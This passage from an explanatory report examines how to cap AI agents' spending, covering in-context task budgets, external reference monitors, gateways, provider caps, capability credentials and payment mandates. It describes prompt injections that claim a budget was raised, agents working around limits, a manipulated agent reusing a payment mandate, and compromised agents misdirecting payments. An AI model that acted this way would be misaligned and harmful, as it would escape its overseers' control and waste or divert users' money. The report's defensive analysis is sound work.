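The model uses the countdown to set priorities and wrap up its work, for example by summarising its findings before the budget runs out. Its reasoning also gets shorter as the budget falls. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 version of *Task budgets* that a budget far too small for the job can make the model refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. Anthropic advises developers to measure their usual token use first and start with a budget near the 99th percentile, a level that all but 1% of tasks stay below.

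Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing. For a hard cap, Anthropic recommends also setting max_tokens, which cuts off the output of each request at a fixed length. Anthropic's sample code for Claude Opus 5.5 has a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a max_tokens value of 128,000, so the model could write twice the task budget in a single request. In fifty such requests, it could write 6.4 million tokens, which would cost $128 at $20 per million. A hard cap on the whole run therefore requires another control, such as a dollar limit in the harness.

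Another gap is that a new user message starts a fresh budget, even if it only asks the model to continue. The countdown also returns to the full total if the developer's own software compacts the history without passing on the remaining amount.

As of late November 2026, task budgets were still in beta. They worked with Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, along with several older models, but not with Sonnet 5. They were also unavailable in Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's agent products.

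### A stated budget is a request

Researchers who favour this approach don't claim it can replace a hard limit. Lamb and colleagues write that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff", because even their trained agents sometimes overspent. BATS and the value tree search both stop when a budget runs out, so their results come from agents that had a hard limit as well as a plan. Another weakness is that agents tend to underestimate what they still need to spend, as Lin and colleagues found.

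*Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that keeps the agent working until it judges the goal complete or has used up its token budget. The harness adds prompts about the goal and the budget at the end of a turn.

Where overspending matters, the stated budget should be lower than the hard limit. An agent with a stated budget of $4 and a hard limit of $5, for example, has some room to finish. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 might have given up sooner with a tally of its spending in its context, but its owners would still have needed a hard limit in case it didn't.

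## The case for limits enforced outside the agent

The case for enforcing limits in an ordinary program outside the model comes from computer security. In the 1970s, researchers in that field worked out the requirements a check must meet to work against an untrusted program.

### The reference monitor

The central idea is the reference monitor, which Anderson described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed some users would be hostile and could run any program they liked. When a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

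Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. If users can alter the monitor, it is worthless. If some programs can run without it, they become part of the security system and have to meet the same standards. If it is too large to test fully, nobody can know that it works in every case.

In Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this protection was off whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. Testers had already broken into the system several times.

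Anderson's list of permissions doesn't change as programs run, but a cumulative limit also needs a running total, and that total needs the same protection as the check. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines a monitor of this kind for AI agents, which allows or blocks each action based on the rules and the record of earlier actions. The paper proves that the actions it allows always satisfy the rules, however the model behaves, provided that the monitor intercepts every action and reads each one correctly.

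To enforce a spending cap, a monitor must know what each action costs. If the meter records a $5 call as free, the recorded total can stay under the cap while the bill grows. Khan's catalogue shows that monitors can get costs wrong in practice.

In another respect, cumulative limits are an easy case, because a monitor can check a total without judging anyone's intentions. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, points out that whether an action is legitimate often depends on the user's intentions, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions will therefore block some honest work or let some attacks through. By contrast, a sixth $100 refund in one day exceeds a $500 daily limit whatever the customer's reasons.

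### Why a counter in the context is not enough

A counter in the model's context meets none of Anderson's requirements. It isn't tamper-proof, because the context also holds web pages, emails and tool results that other people wrote. Any of these can contain a prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the model. An attacker could use one to tell the model that the user has raised the budget or that the count has restarted. The harness can also lose the counter when it compacts the history.

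The model can also act without checking the counter, and even when the counter is accurate, as with the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets, stopping still depends on the model. Developers have also seen agents work around limits placed on them. No one can test a large model on every context it might meet, but a program that adds two numbers and compares the result with a third is easy to check.

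A budget enforced outside the agent does not stop injected instructions from using it up. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent with a limited budget for sending messages. The agent reads an email containing an attacker's instructions and sends the message the attacker wants, which uses up the budget. The monitor then enforces the limit by blocking the agent's own reply.

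### Disk quotas and processor time

Operating systems have enforced limits from outside the program for decades. On a shared Unix computer, a disk quota gives each user a soft limit, a hard limit and a grace period, often a week. Suppose the soft limit is 10 gigabytes and the hard limit is 12. A user with 11 gigabytes of files gets a warning but can continue saving. If the user is still above 10 gigabytes when the week ends, the system blocks further saving until the user deletes enough files to get below the soft limit. At 12 gigabytes, it blocks further saving immediately, even during the grace period.

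A grace period gives users time to tidy up. An agent can't take back what it has spent, so a grace period would only let it spend more.

Processor time is a closer match, since a program can't return it. According to the Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* page, each process (a running program) can have a soft and a hard limit on the seconds of processor time it uses. If these limits are 60 and 70 seconds, the kernel (the core of the operating system) sends the process a signal at 60. The signal ends the process by default, but a program can catch it and use the remaining time to save its work. If the process keeps running, the kernel repeats the signal every second until 70, when it sends a kill signal that no program can catch or ignore. This resembles giving an agent a stated budget of $4 and a hard limit of $5.

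An ordinary process can lower its own hard limit but can't raise it. But the limit applies to each process separately. A child process inherits the limit but starts its own count, so a process with a 70-second limit that starts ten children could use 770 seconds in total.

### Control groups

Linux control groups close this gap by arranging processes in a tree and counting their resource use at every level. If a group is limited to 8 gigabytes of memory and contains two agents limited to 6 gigabytes each, one agent using 5 leaves only 3 for the other. The group's limit holds even though the agents' limits add up to 12.

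Control groups limit how much memory a group uses at any moment and how fast it uses the processor, so they don't cap its lifetime total. Their tree structure is still a good model for budgets. A company could allow $5 per task, $100 per team each day and $20,000 a month overall, and count every charge against all three.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these controls suit agents by recording 144 coding tasks. The kernel slows a group down and reclaims memory above one memory threshold, and kills processes above a higher one. Both suit agents poorly because agents use memory in short bursts. In the most extreme task, an agent averaged 264 megabytes but peaked at 4,060 while running a tool. Setting a limit near the peak wastes most of the memory, but setting it near the average gets the agent killed during a burst.

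Killing an agent is also more disruptive than killing most programs, because the agent loses its conversation so far and a second attempt may go quite differently. In one experiment, three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Their prototype puts each tool call in its own group within the agent's group. It slows or freezes a call that uses too much memory, and if the call still fails, it tells the agent why and suggests a smaller job. The researchers replayed three recorded runs on a machine with too little memory for all of them. The kernel killed one run without the prototype, but all three finished with it. Because the runs were recorded, the test doesn't show whether a live agent would make good use of the advice.

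### Resource containers

A limit also has to count the right thing. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, argued that operating systems were wrong to track resource use by process. At the time, systems used the process both to isolate programs from each other and to account for memory and processor time. But a web server might handle thousands of visitors' connections in a single process, so the system couldn't limit what one visitor used. A single request could also involve several processes, and some of the kernel's work on network traffic was charged to whichever process happened to be running.

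Their solution was to give each activity, such as serving one visitor, a separate account called a resource container. When the server turns from one visitor to another, it switches containers, and the kernel counts all further work, including its own, against the new one. Work in several processes can count against the same container. The researchers built this into a version of Unix.

Agents have the same problem with API keys, the passwords that software uses to call a paid service. One key may serve hundreds of runs, and one run may use several keys, so a limit on a key can't isolate a runaway task. The equivalent of a resource container is a label attached to everything a run does. In the 1999 design, the server program chose which container its work counted toward, which is reasonable when the operator trusts that program. With an agent, the harness should attach the label, because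 otherwise the agent could label its work as another run's.

### Where the analogy breaks

Hardware timers return control to the kernel many times a second, so the kernel can interrupt a process mid-work, soon after it reaches its time limit. A model call or a payment, however, usually runs to completion once started. If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget, a harness that checks only the total so far will allow another call, which might cost $2.

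A harness can sometimes cancel a model's answer while it is still arriving, but it can't recall a payment. As *Kairos* notes, an action that affects an outside party becomes irreversible once the system sends it, so the monitor has to hold it beforehand. If the monitor refuses a held payment, it must tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the payment had gone through.

The kernel also hands out memory and processor time itself, so it knows exactly how much each process has used. A program that limits an agent's spending often has to estimate the price or wait for another company to report it. And no single program controls everything an agent can spend money on. Limits therefore sit in several places, each with its own blind spots:

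| Where the limit sits | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Steps, tokens and tool calls in its own run | Other harnesses, and charges that continue after a tool call ends |
| Gateway | Requests sent through it from any harness | Requests sent directly to a service |
| Model provider | All use of its models on one account | Servers, purchases and other providers' models |
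| Cloud account | Servers, storage and other services on its bill | Refunds, card payments and other companies' bills |

The accounting agent's loop of 15,000 calls would have been easiest to stop in the harness. But in the DN42 scan, the servers kept costing money after the tool calls that created them had finished, so the total cost was visible only in the cloud account.

Gateways cover more than one harness. For example, Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that caps each developer's spending by day, week or month. Once a developer passes the cap, the gateway refuses the next request. It measures spending by its own estimate of the cost, which may differ from the provider's bill.

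A gateway meets the requirement to check every action only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes that cloud services reject every credential except the broker's, so the agent has to go through the broker. This is a stronger guarantee than asking developers to send their traffic through a gateway, but it requires control over how each service accepts credentials, which is difficult when other companies run the services.

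### TokenOps: a budget for one run

Microsoft built TokenOps, an open-source tool, to limit the cost of a single run, even one that spans several agents, keys and machines. Every call carries the run's ID. A small piece of code wraps the model client and the tools. Before each call, it checks how much the run has spent and then allows, changes or blocks the call. Afterwards, it records the actual cost in a ledger shared by all the agents in the run.

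TokenOps has ten policies. One caps the total, and the others address what drives it up: the size of each call, the number of times the agent loops and the number of sub-agents working at once. It prefers to steer a run before halting it. Microsoft demonstrated this with a research agent whose search results were deliberately garbled, so that it kept searching:

1. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer from what it had.
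2. When the longest possible answer to the next call would no longer fit the budget, TokenOps shortened the allowed answer.
3. At the cap, it halted the run. It refuses all later calls until an operator resumes the run.

No language model takes part in these decisions. Microsoft's reason is that it doesn't want "the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself".

An early version had a bug that none of the tests caught. The research agent handed its findings to a second agent that wrote a summary, and each ran in its own process with its own counter. Both counters started at zero, so a $2 cap on the run allowed $2 for each agent, or $4 in total. Linux's per-process limits have the same weakness. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into the shared ledger.

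By default, the wrapper saves time by reading a local copy of the total and updating the shared ledger after each call. Two agents running at the same time could therefore still spend the same remaining money. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip.

Microsoft compared TokenOps with no controls in 27 trials using two agent frameworks. The average cost per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% (18 runs) to 96% (26 runs). These figures are encouraging but are little evidence of how useful the runs were. An uncontrolled run that produced a good answer over the cap counts as a failure, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A comparison with a plain spending cap would also have shown how much the steering adds.

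TokenOps fits Anderson's standards in that it keeps the decision out of the model and uses simple rules, but the wrapper only covers calls that go through it. If the agent can also run its own code that calls a paid service, the operator needs to keep the service's keys out of the agent's reach or put a gateway in front of the service.

The important choice is what a limit counts, and a gateway can count requests by run if the harness sends the run's ID with each one. Microsoft argues that gateways can't enforce limits on a run because they count requests by key and don't track runs. That is true of a gateway that receives only a key, but Microsoft's own reference list includes documentation on session budgets for agents in LiteLLM, a popular gateway.

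### AWS's advice on gateways

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends putting cost controls outside the agent's loop, so that manipulating the prompt can't remove them. On AWS's platform, a gateway checks the agent's tool calls against rules written in Cedar, a policy language.

AWS advises setting budgets for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day. Suppose these are $0.50, $5 and $100. A single model call costing more than $0.50 would break the cycle limit. A loop of 10-cent calls would stay within that limit but reach the task limit after 50 calls. If many tasks went wrong this way, the daily limit would stop them after 20 tasks. AWS also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because each one can add charges for both the outside service and the tokens needed to read the result.

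For sustained heavy use, AWS suggests throttling, which slows requests as the daily budget runs low. It reserves cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

The guidance doesn't specify which component keeps the running total. A Cedar rule is stateless, so it can refuse a call when the day's spending is above $100 only if another component adds up the spending and passes in the figure. That component needs as much protection as the gateway.

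AWS also presents no measurements of how well these controls work. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* places enforced per-cycle, per-task and daily budgets at the third of five maturity levels. Companies at the lowest level find out about overruns from the monthly bill.

### What the providers' caps do

If other limits fail, the company that bills for an agent's usage can still cap its spending. Two of the largest cloud providers added hard caps in 2026. Google Cloud's entered public preview on 28 July (Nambi, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, 2026). AWS followed on 16 September, according to Willison's *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), which argues that such caps should be on unless the customer removes them. AWS has so far made its cap available to a limited number of customers.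 The Google details below come from Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| Provider | What a monthly cap covers | Alerts | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or one project | At amounts the customer chooses | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | An organisation or one workspace | Notifications for workspaces | Requests fail |
| AWS | One project | At 50%, 75% and 90%, or on a forecast of reaching the limit within 10 days | All the project's resources stop |
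| Google Cloud | One service in one project | At 50%, 80% and 100% | New requests to that service fail |

At OpenAI, a customer who enters a monthly limit must also switch on enforcement, or requests will continue past it. The meaning of this setting has changed. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted text from OpenAI's interface stating that requests above a project's limit would be rejected. A customer later reported in a forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the limits were only notifications. Anyone relying on a provider's cap should check that it still blocks requests, for example by setting a very low limit on a test project.

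Anthropic automatically caps monthly spending at $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale, but sets no cap on the Custom tier. The Scale cap is four times the accounting agent's $50,000 loss, so large customers need to set a lower limit themselves. They can set one for the whole organisation or for a workspace, which is a division of the account. A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, but the organisation's limit covers all usage.

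Google's caps act on costs estimated at list prices, because actual costs can take more than a day to appear. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore lose access after spending about $800. Requests already under way still finish, and the customer pays for any overshoot. Nambi writes that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. That is fast enough for most agents, but at the accounting agent's rate of $830 a minute, a five-minute delay would cost over $4,000.

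Google's caps also cover only four services: the Gemini API, its platform for building agents, and two services for running code. They don't cover ordinary rented servers, which caused the DN42 bill. If someone lifts a cap after it has taken effect, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount.

A monthly cap is a poor limit on a runaway agent because it has to be large. A company that normally spends $50,000 a month needs a cap above that figure, and one faulty run early in the month could use most of it. Microsoft also argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent because the total is known only after the run has finished, though newer caps act sooner.

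AWS's limit covers a project's servers as well as its AI services, so it's the best match for the DN42 case, although it arrived four months too late. AWS also offers earlier controls based on a forecast of when the project will reach its limit. They block new resources about seven days before that date, pause idle resources at about five days and pause the most expensive ones at about four. These controls suit a bill that climbs over weeks better than an agent that spends the whole budget in an afternoon. If the owner takes no action for 90 days after AWS pauses a project, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

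## The case for putting the limit in the credential

A harness or gateway limits only the spending that goes through it, so the operator has to find and close every other route. Limiting the credential avoids this search. If an agent's only means of payment is a credential worth $50, it can't spend more than $50, whether it pays through the harness, a script it wrote or another agent. Oversights also tend to do less harm, because an agent can't spend anything until someone gives it a credential, whereas it can spend without limit if someone forgets to put it behind the gateway.

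An AWS key limited to $100 of server time would have contained the damage in the DN42 scan, provided that AWS shut down the running servers when the money ran out.

### Capabilities and accounts

Most online services decide what to allow by checking which account a request comes from. Suppose an employee can spend $10,000 a month through her company's purchasing system, and she asks an agent to buy a $40 book. If the agent logs in with her account, it can also spend up to $10,000.

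A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. It works like a cinema ticket, since the usher checks the ticket and not the holder's name. The employee could give the agent a capability to spend $40 at one bookshop and nothing else. The agent could then make a weaker capability for a sub-agent, such as $15 at the same shop, but not a stronger one.

In a capability-based operating system, the kernel keeps capabilities in memory that programs can't alter. When capabilities pass between companies, a digital signature can protect them instead, because any change to the signed text makes the signature invalid.

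Capabilities also limit the damage from a prompt injection. An attacker who hijacks an agent with the employee's full authority could spend her whole $10,000, but an agent with the narrow capability could lose only $40, and only at the bookshop. However, a capability can leak, and anyone who copies it may be able to use it. Some designs reduce this risk by requiring the agent to prove that it also holds a secret key tied to the credential.

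### Budgets as objects

Capability systems represented budgets as objects long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, began building the operating system later known as KeyKOS. A process in KeyKOS could run only if it had a meter, an object holding an amount of processor time. Meters formed a tree, and as a process ran, the kernel charged the time to its meter and to every meter above it. When one of them ran out, the kernel stopped the process and called the meter's keeper, a program that could supply more time or leave the process stopped.

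Space banks did the same for storage. A process that needed disk space had to get it from a bank and could set up a smaller bank, with its own limit, for another process. Destroying a bank could recover all the space it had handed out, which suits storage better than a count that only goes up.

In the newer design of the seL4 kernel, a thread (a running strand of a program) needs an object called a scheduling context to run. The scheduling context has a budget and a period, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10. After using its 2 milliseconds, the thread has to wait for the budget to refill. This limits the rate but not the total, which in this example can grow by up to 12 minutes of processor time per hour. A server can also run on the scheduling context of the program that called it, so the work counts against the caller's budget, much as it counted against a visitor's resource container in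 the 1999 web server design.

The closest model for money is the purse in E, a programming language from the late 1990s. A purse is an object with a balance. To move $20 from one purse to another, the program checks that both hold the same currency, that the amount isn't negative and that the first purse holds at least $20. It then subtracts $20 from the first and adds it to the second, so their combined balance stays the same.

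Only the holder of a separate object, the mint, can create new money. If a company puts $500 into purses for ten agents, they can divide it, pass it on or pool it, but together they can never spend more than $500. Copying a reference to a purse doesn't help, because both copies lead to the same balance. The check for negative amounts matters as well, since a transfer of −$20 would otherwise take money out of the receiving purse. (A programming language can catch some of these errors before a program runs by giving budgets a type that code can't copy.)

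### A proxy that counts

Most services that agents use don't offer purses or meters, but a small program can add a budget to an ordinary key. Suppose an operator wants to allow 20 deletions. The operator gives the real key to a proxy and gives the agent a reference to the proxy. For each request, the proxy subtracts one from its count and passes the request on. When the count reaches zero, the proxy discards the key, and the agent's reference becomes useless.

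If the agent shares the reference with three sub-agents, all four draw on the same 20 deletions. The operator can also revoke access early by telling the proxy to discard the key. To limit spending instead of the number of uses, the proxy subtracts the price of each request from a budget.

A proxy of this kind is similar to a gateway, but a gateway identifies each caller and looks up that caller's budget, whereas each proxy has a single budget of its own and treats every caller alike. Both depend on the agent having no other copy of the real key.

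### A ceiling without a balance

A purse works because one program holds the balance and every payment goes through it. An agent that deals with many companies may not have such a program. Signed tokens are popular in such cases because a merchant who knows the issuer's public key can check a token's signature without contacting anyone.

The signature proves that the issuer set a ceiling of $50. It can't show how much of the $50 is left, because the issuer wrote the text before the agent spent anything. If the agent shows the token to two merchants that share no record, each finds a valid $50 and together they may accept $100. With n such merchants, each keeping its own tally, a ceiling of B allows

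total spending ≤ n × B.

If the merchants keep no tally at all, the same token can authorise payment after payment until it expires.

The Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, shows both the strengths of signed tokens and this gap. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a token made of signed blocks. In one example, a person's system signs a first block that allows searching and email, with a $5 budget and a 30-minute expiry. A coordinating agent adds a block that gives a specialist agent only search access, with a $1 budget. The specialist sends the whole chain with its request, and the search service checks every signature and confirms that no block grants more than the one before it.

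An agent can therefore narrow a token without going back to the issuer. In OAuth, the most common system for granting one program access to another, only the issuing server can do this. The holder of a macaroon, an earlier kind of token, can also narrow it, but a service needs the issuer's secret to check it, so any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one.

The budgets in the Agent Identity Protocol are "per-token authorization ceilings, not running balances", and Prakash leaves enforcing totals to the software that runs the agents. When the specialist makes a request, the service checks that the stated budget isn't negative but doesn't add up earlier spending. The agent can add a final block with the actual cost, but it reports that figure itself, after the money has been spent.

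Suppose an agent held a token with a 50-cent ceiling for one hour and made 50-cent calls at the accounting agent's pace of 250 a minute. If nobody kept a total, it could spend $7,500. Delegation has the same weakness. An agent with a $5 token could give 20 sub-agents tokens of 50 cents each, for a total of $10, and every token would pass the check against its parent. The protocol limits how many times agents can pass a token down the chain, but not how many sub-agents can receive one at the same level.

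In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempts across six kinds of attack, including forged tokens, expired tokens and calls to tools that the token didn't cover. It also rejected 100 attempts to pass on more authority than a token held. Checking a chain took less than a millisecond. These results support the claim that an agent can't raise its own limit. None of the six attacks reused a valid token, and Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent reuse before it expires.

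### Ledgers, single-use tokens and prepaid balances

A shared ledger closes the gap by giving every merchant or agent the same record to check. In *TrustBound* (2026), a design for payments by agents, a trusted coordinator must claim a spending allowance from a ledger before any work starts. On a trip with a $500 budget, claiming $300 for one task leaves $200 for everything else. If the coordinator retires the $300 allowance, no one can start new spending under it, but the ledger keeps the $300 reserved because some of it may already be spent or on its way.

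This is safe but wasteful. If the task had spent only $40, the other $260 would be unavailable, and the system can't yet return it to the budget automatically. An unclaimed allowance does go back into the budget.

Blockchains already provide a shared ledger. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), describes allowances that let an agent transfer up to a set amount of its owner's digital currency. Every payment in that currency goes through the same program, which checks it against the allowance, so the agent can't spend the full allowance at each of two merchants.

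Single-use tokens need a simpler record, because a checker only has to record which tokens have been used. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, built a checker that gives each payment authorisation a one-time number and ties it to a task, agent and merchant. The checker looks up the number and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests with the same number can't both succeed. It can delete a number once the authorisation expires, which keeps the record small.

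In a simulation, the checker stopped every reused or redirected authorisation, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per authorisation when handling 10,000 a second. A baseline that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none, but it had no way to detect reuse, so the comparison proves little. The speed is more informative, since it suggests that keeping track of used tokens adds little delay, at least when one service does all the checking.

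Making tokens single-use doesn't limit the total unless the issuer also limits how many it hands out. Ten single-use tokens of $50 authorise $500. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a design from their company, ChainIT, that has both controls. Suppose an agent with a $500 budget is booking a $120 hotel room. The system reserves $120, leaving $380, then issues a credential for exactly that payment to that hotel. Paying uses up the credential, and if the hotel or price changes, the credential no longer matches the payment.

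A prepaid credential draws on a single balance wherever it is used. If a card holds $50, each merchant has to ask the card's issuer for the money, and the issuer refuses once the $50 is gone. Prepaid transit cards can work without contacting the issuer because they store the balance on a chip that resists tampering. A software token lacks this protection because anyone can copy it, along with the balance stored in it.

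The drawback of prepaying is that an agent can't use money left over in another agent's budget. If a company divides $500 equally among ten agents, one that needs $70 has to stop at $50, even if the others finish with $300 unspent. Smaller budgets limit the damage each agent can do but make such shortfalls more common.

All of these remedies again require someone to keep and protect a record, which signed tokens seemed to make unnecessary. The credential still determines which record applies, and it goes wherever the agent goes. Stripe's card limits, which carry over to a replacement card, work this way.

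### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies limits to shopping through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay on a person's behalf. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The protocol has a checkout mandate, which covers the purchase and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or other means of payment.

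A person who isn't there to approve the final purchase signs an open mandate in advance. An example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The payment then takes four steps:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a trusted screen shows them to the user. No language model may run this screen.
2. The user approves, and the screen signs the open mandates. They name the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching secret key.
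3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent gets a signed checkout from the merchant and signs closed mandates for that exact purchase.
4. The credential provider and the merchant each check the closed mandate they receive against the conditions in the matching open one.

The table lists the main conditions that AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines for payments.

| Condition | What it limits | Needs a record of earlier payments |
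|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment | No |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive money | No |
| Execution date | When payment can take place | No |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate | Yes |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent can pay, and how many times | Yes |

To enforce a budget, the checker adds the requested amount to all earlier payments under the mandate and accepts the request only if the total is within the budget. Suppose a mandate has a $1,000 budget and allows 12 monthly payments, and each payment is $100. The checker accepts the first ten but rejects the eleventh because it would bring the total to $1,100, even though the recurrence limit allows two more.

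AP2 has cumulative limits, but the signed mandate contains only the maximum, so whoever checks the mandate has to keep the running total. If a user allowed two cards from different credential providers, and the providers shared no record, each could start counting from zero.

Some software doesn't track cumulative use at all yet. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, a product that checks payment requests from agents, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but doesn't enforce them, though enforcement is on its roadmap. Anyone relying on a budget in a mandate should find out which company keeps the total.

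The units are also unclear. AP2 expresses payments in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99, but its sample budget is 1000.00, with no stated unit. A program would stop at $10 if it read this as cents and at $1,000 if it read it as dollars. A similar mistake elsewhere could make a limit a hundred times too high.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also describes a "double spend", in which a manipulated agent reuses one open mandate to approve several purchases. The agent must not sign a purchase that overlaps an earlier one unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent also narrows the open mandate itself after a successful payment.

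This makes part of the protection depend on the agent, which the mandate is supposed to restrain. The agent's software can keep the signing key and the receipts out of the language model's reach, and AP2 requires this for the receipts. Even so, a credential provider that keeps its own record is safer than one that trusts the agent to stop.

AP2 could support one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, but the current version doesn't cover this. A user can set one agent's budget but has no standard way to let that agent divide it among other agents.

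### Valid payments that add up

Purchases can add up like the refunds described earlier. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of three $90 purchases that each pass a $100 limit but together break a $250 daily limit. The violation goes unnoticed if no component adds up the purchases.

Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey. They argue that a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing, and that several agents working together can spread payments across their identities. They reason from how the systems work and don't measure how often this happens. They also overstate the problem when they write that existing payment rules don't capture cumulative spending, because their survey describes digital wallets that can check cumulative limits before each payment.

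Splitting payments across identities is harder to stop than splitting them over time. A $250 budget on one mandate stops an agent from making three $90 purchases under it. But if the user has signed a $250 mandate for each of four agents, the agents can spend $1,000 in total without exceeding any budget. To prevent this, the issuer has to set a limit for the user or company as a whole and count spending under every credential against it.

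### A signed limit higher than the user's

A credential enforces the limit written in it, which may not be the limit the user wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes the security of AP2's current version. In one of its demonstrations, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50, but the mandate the user signed had a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who could receive the money. The merchant charged $80, and the payment met every signed condition.

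The signatures worked as designed, but the failure came earlier, when the agent turned the request into a mandate using terms supplied by the merchant. The part of the agent that should have caught the difference between the request and the mandate was a language model, and a change to its instructions had made it too lenient. The approval screen showed the $80 ceiling but presented it as headroom for the checkout, and the user accepted it.

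Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the mandate with the user's own limit. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, show when the payee is unrestricted, and reject any maximum above the user's limit. They also recommend treating a merchant's text as information about the price, never as a reason to raise the limit. The argument for keeping a meter outside the model also applies to setting the limit.

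The researchers catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of system. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. The demonstration shows that this failure is possible, but not how often real users would approve such a mandate. The mandate still limited the loss. The user overpaid by $30, whereas an agent with an ordinary card could have spent up to the card's limit.

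### ActWithin and the limits of a money cap

A cap on money isn't always the tightest limit. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang et al., November 2026) studies an agent that pays a batch of bills while the payer is away. In its example, the payer approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, approves one alternative recipient for each payment, and allows at most one change of recipient across the batch.

Suppose the business then decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments are due before the payment service can verify this decision, so the signed permissions for all eight possible payments still work. A compromised agent could use them to pay the wrong people.

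One safeguard is to cap the money that can go to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or the agent couldn't make the correct change. But the agent could then send the 12 units to the old recipient and all three 4-unit payments to alternative ones. Those three payments total 12 units, which is within the cap, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

ActWithin instead limits the number of payments to alternative recipients, in this case to one. The agent can still send the 12 units to the old recipient and one 4-unit payment to an alternative, so it can misdirect at most 16 units.

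No other limit could do better without blocking some plan that the payer approved. One approved plan changes the recipient of a 4-unit payment and leaves the 12-unit payment alone. If the agent carries out that plan from start to finish, the payment service can't tell it from an honest run, and 16 units go to the wrong people. In general, if the payer allows up to q changes and a change never alters the amount, the worst possible loss is the sum of the 2q largest payments:

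worst loss = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_2q,

where w_1 is the largest payment, w_2 the next largest, and so on. If 2q is more than the number of payments, the whole batch is at risk.

The researchers compared this count limit with the tightest workable money cap. The count limit lowered the worst possible loss by 16% to 17% on 356,613 simulated transaction amounts, grouped into batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter of the recipients could change. The reduction was 10% to 13% on 1,980 amounts from a set of controlled payment scenarios, but only 2.7% when the researchers kept those scenarios in their original form and allowed one change. The two limits allow the same worst possible loss whenever at least half of the payments can change.

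They also ran both limits on a local copy of software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, using test money. Two of the eight payments in the batch could change. All 37 approved combinations went through under either limit. The largest misdirected sum fell by about 14%, from 93,962 to 81,056 test units.

The batch was worth 125,233 units, so a compromised agent could still have misdirected about 65% of it. Zheng and colleagues point out that reliably checking which plan is current would eliminate the loss, so their limit is for payments that can't wait for that check. They haven't tested the limit with AP2.

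The design also depends on a shared record, because the signed permissions state which payments the agent may make but the wallet software keeps the count. If the payer reissues the permissions, the new ones have to continue the old count, or each reissue would grant another set of changes. The test didn't cover this case. A compromised agent could also use up the allowed changes before an honest request arrives, and approved plans would then no longer be guaranteed to go through.

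## The case for permissions that depend on past actions

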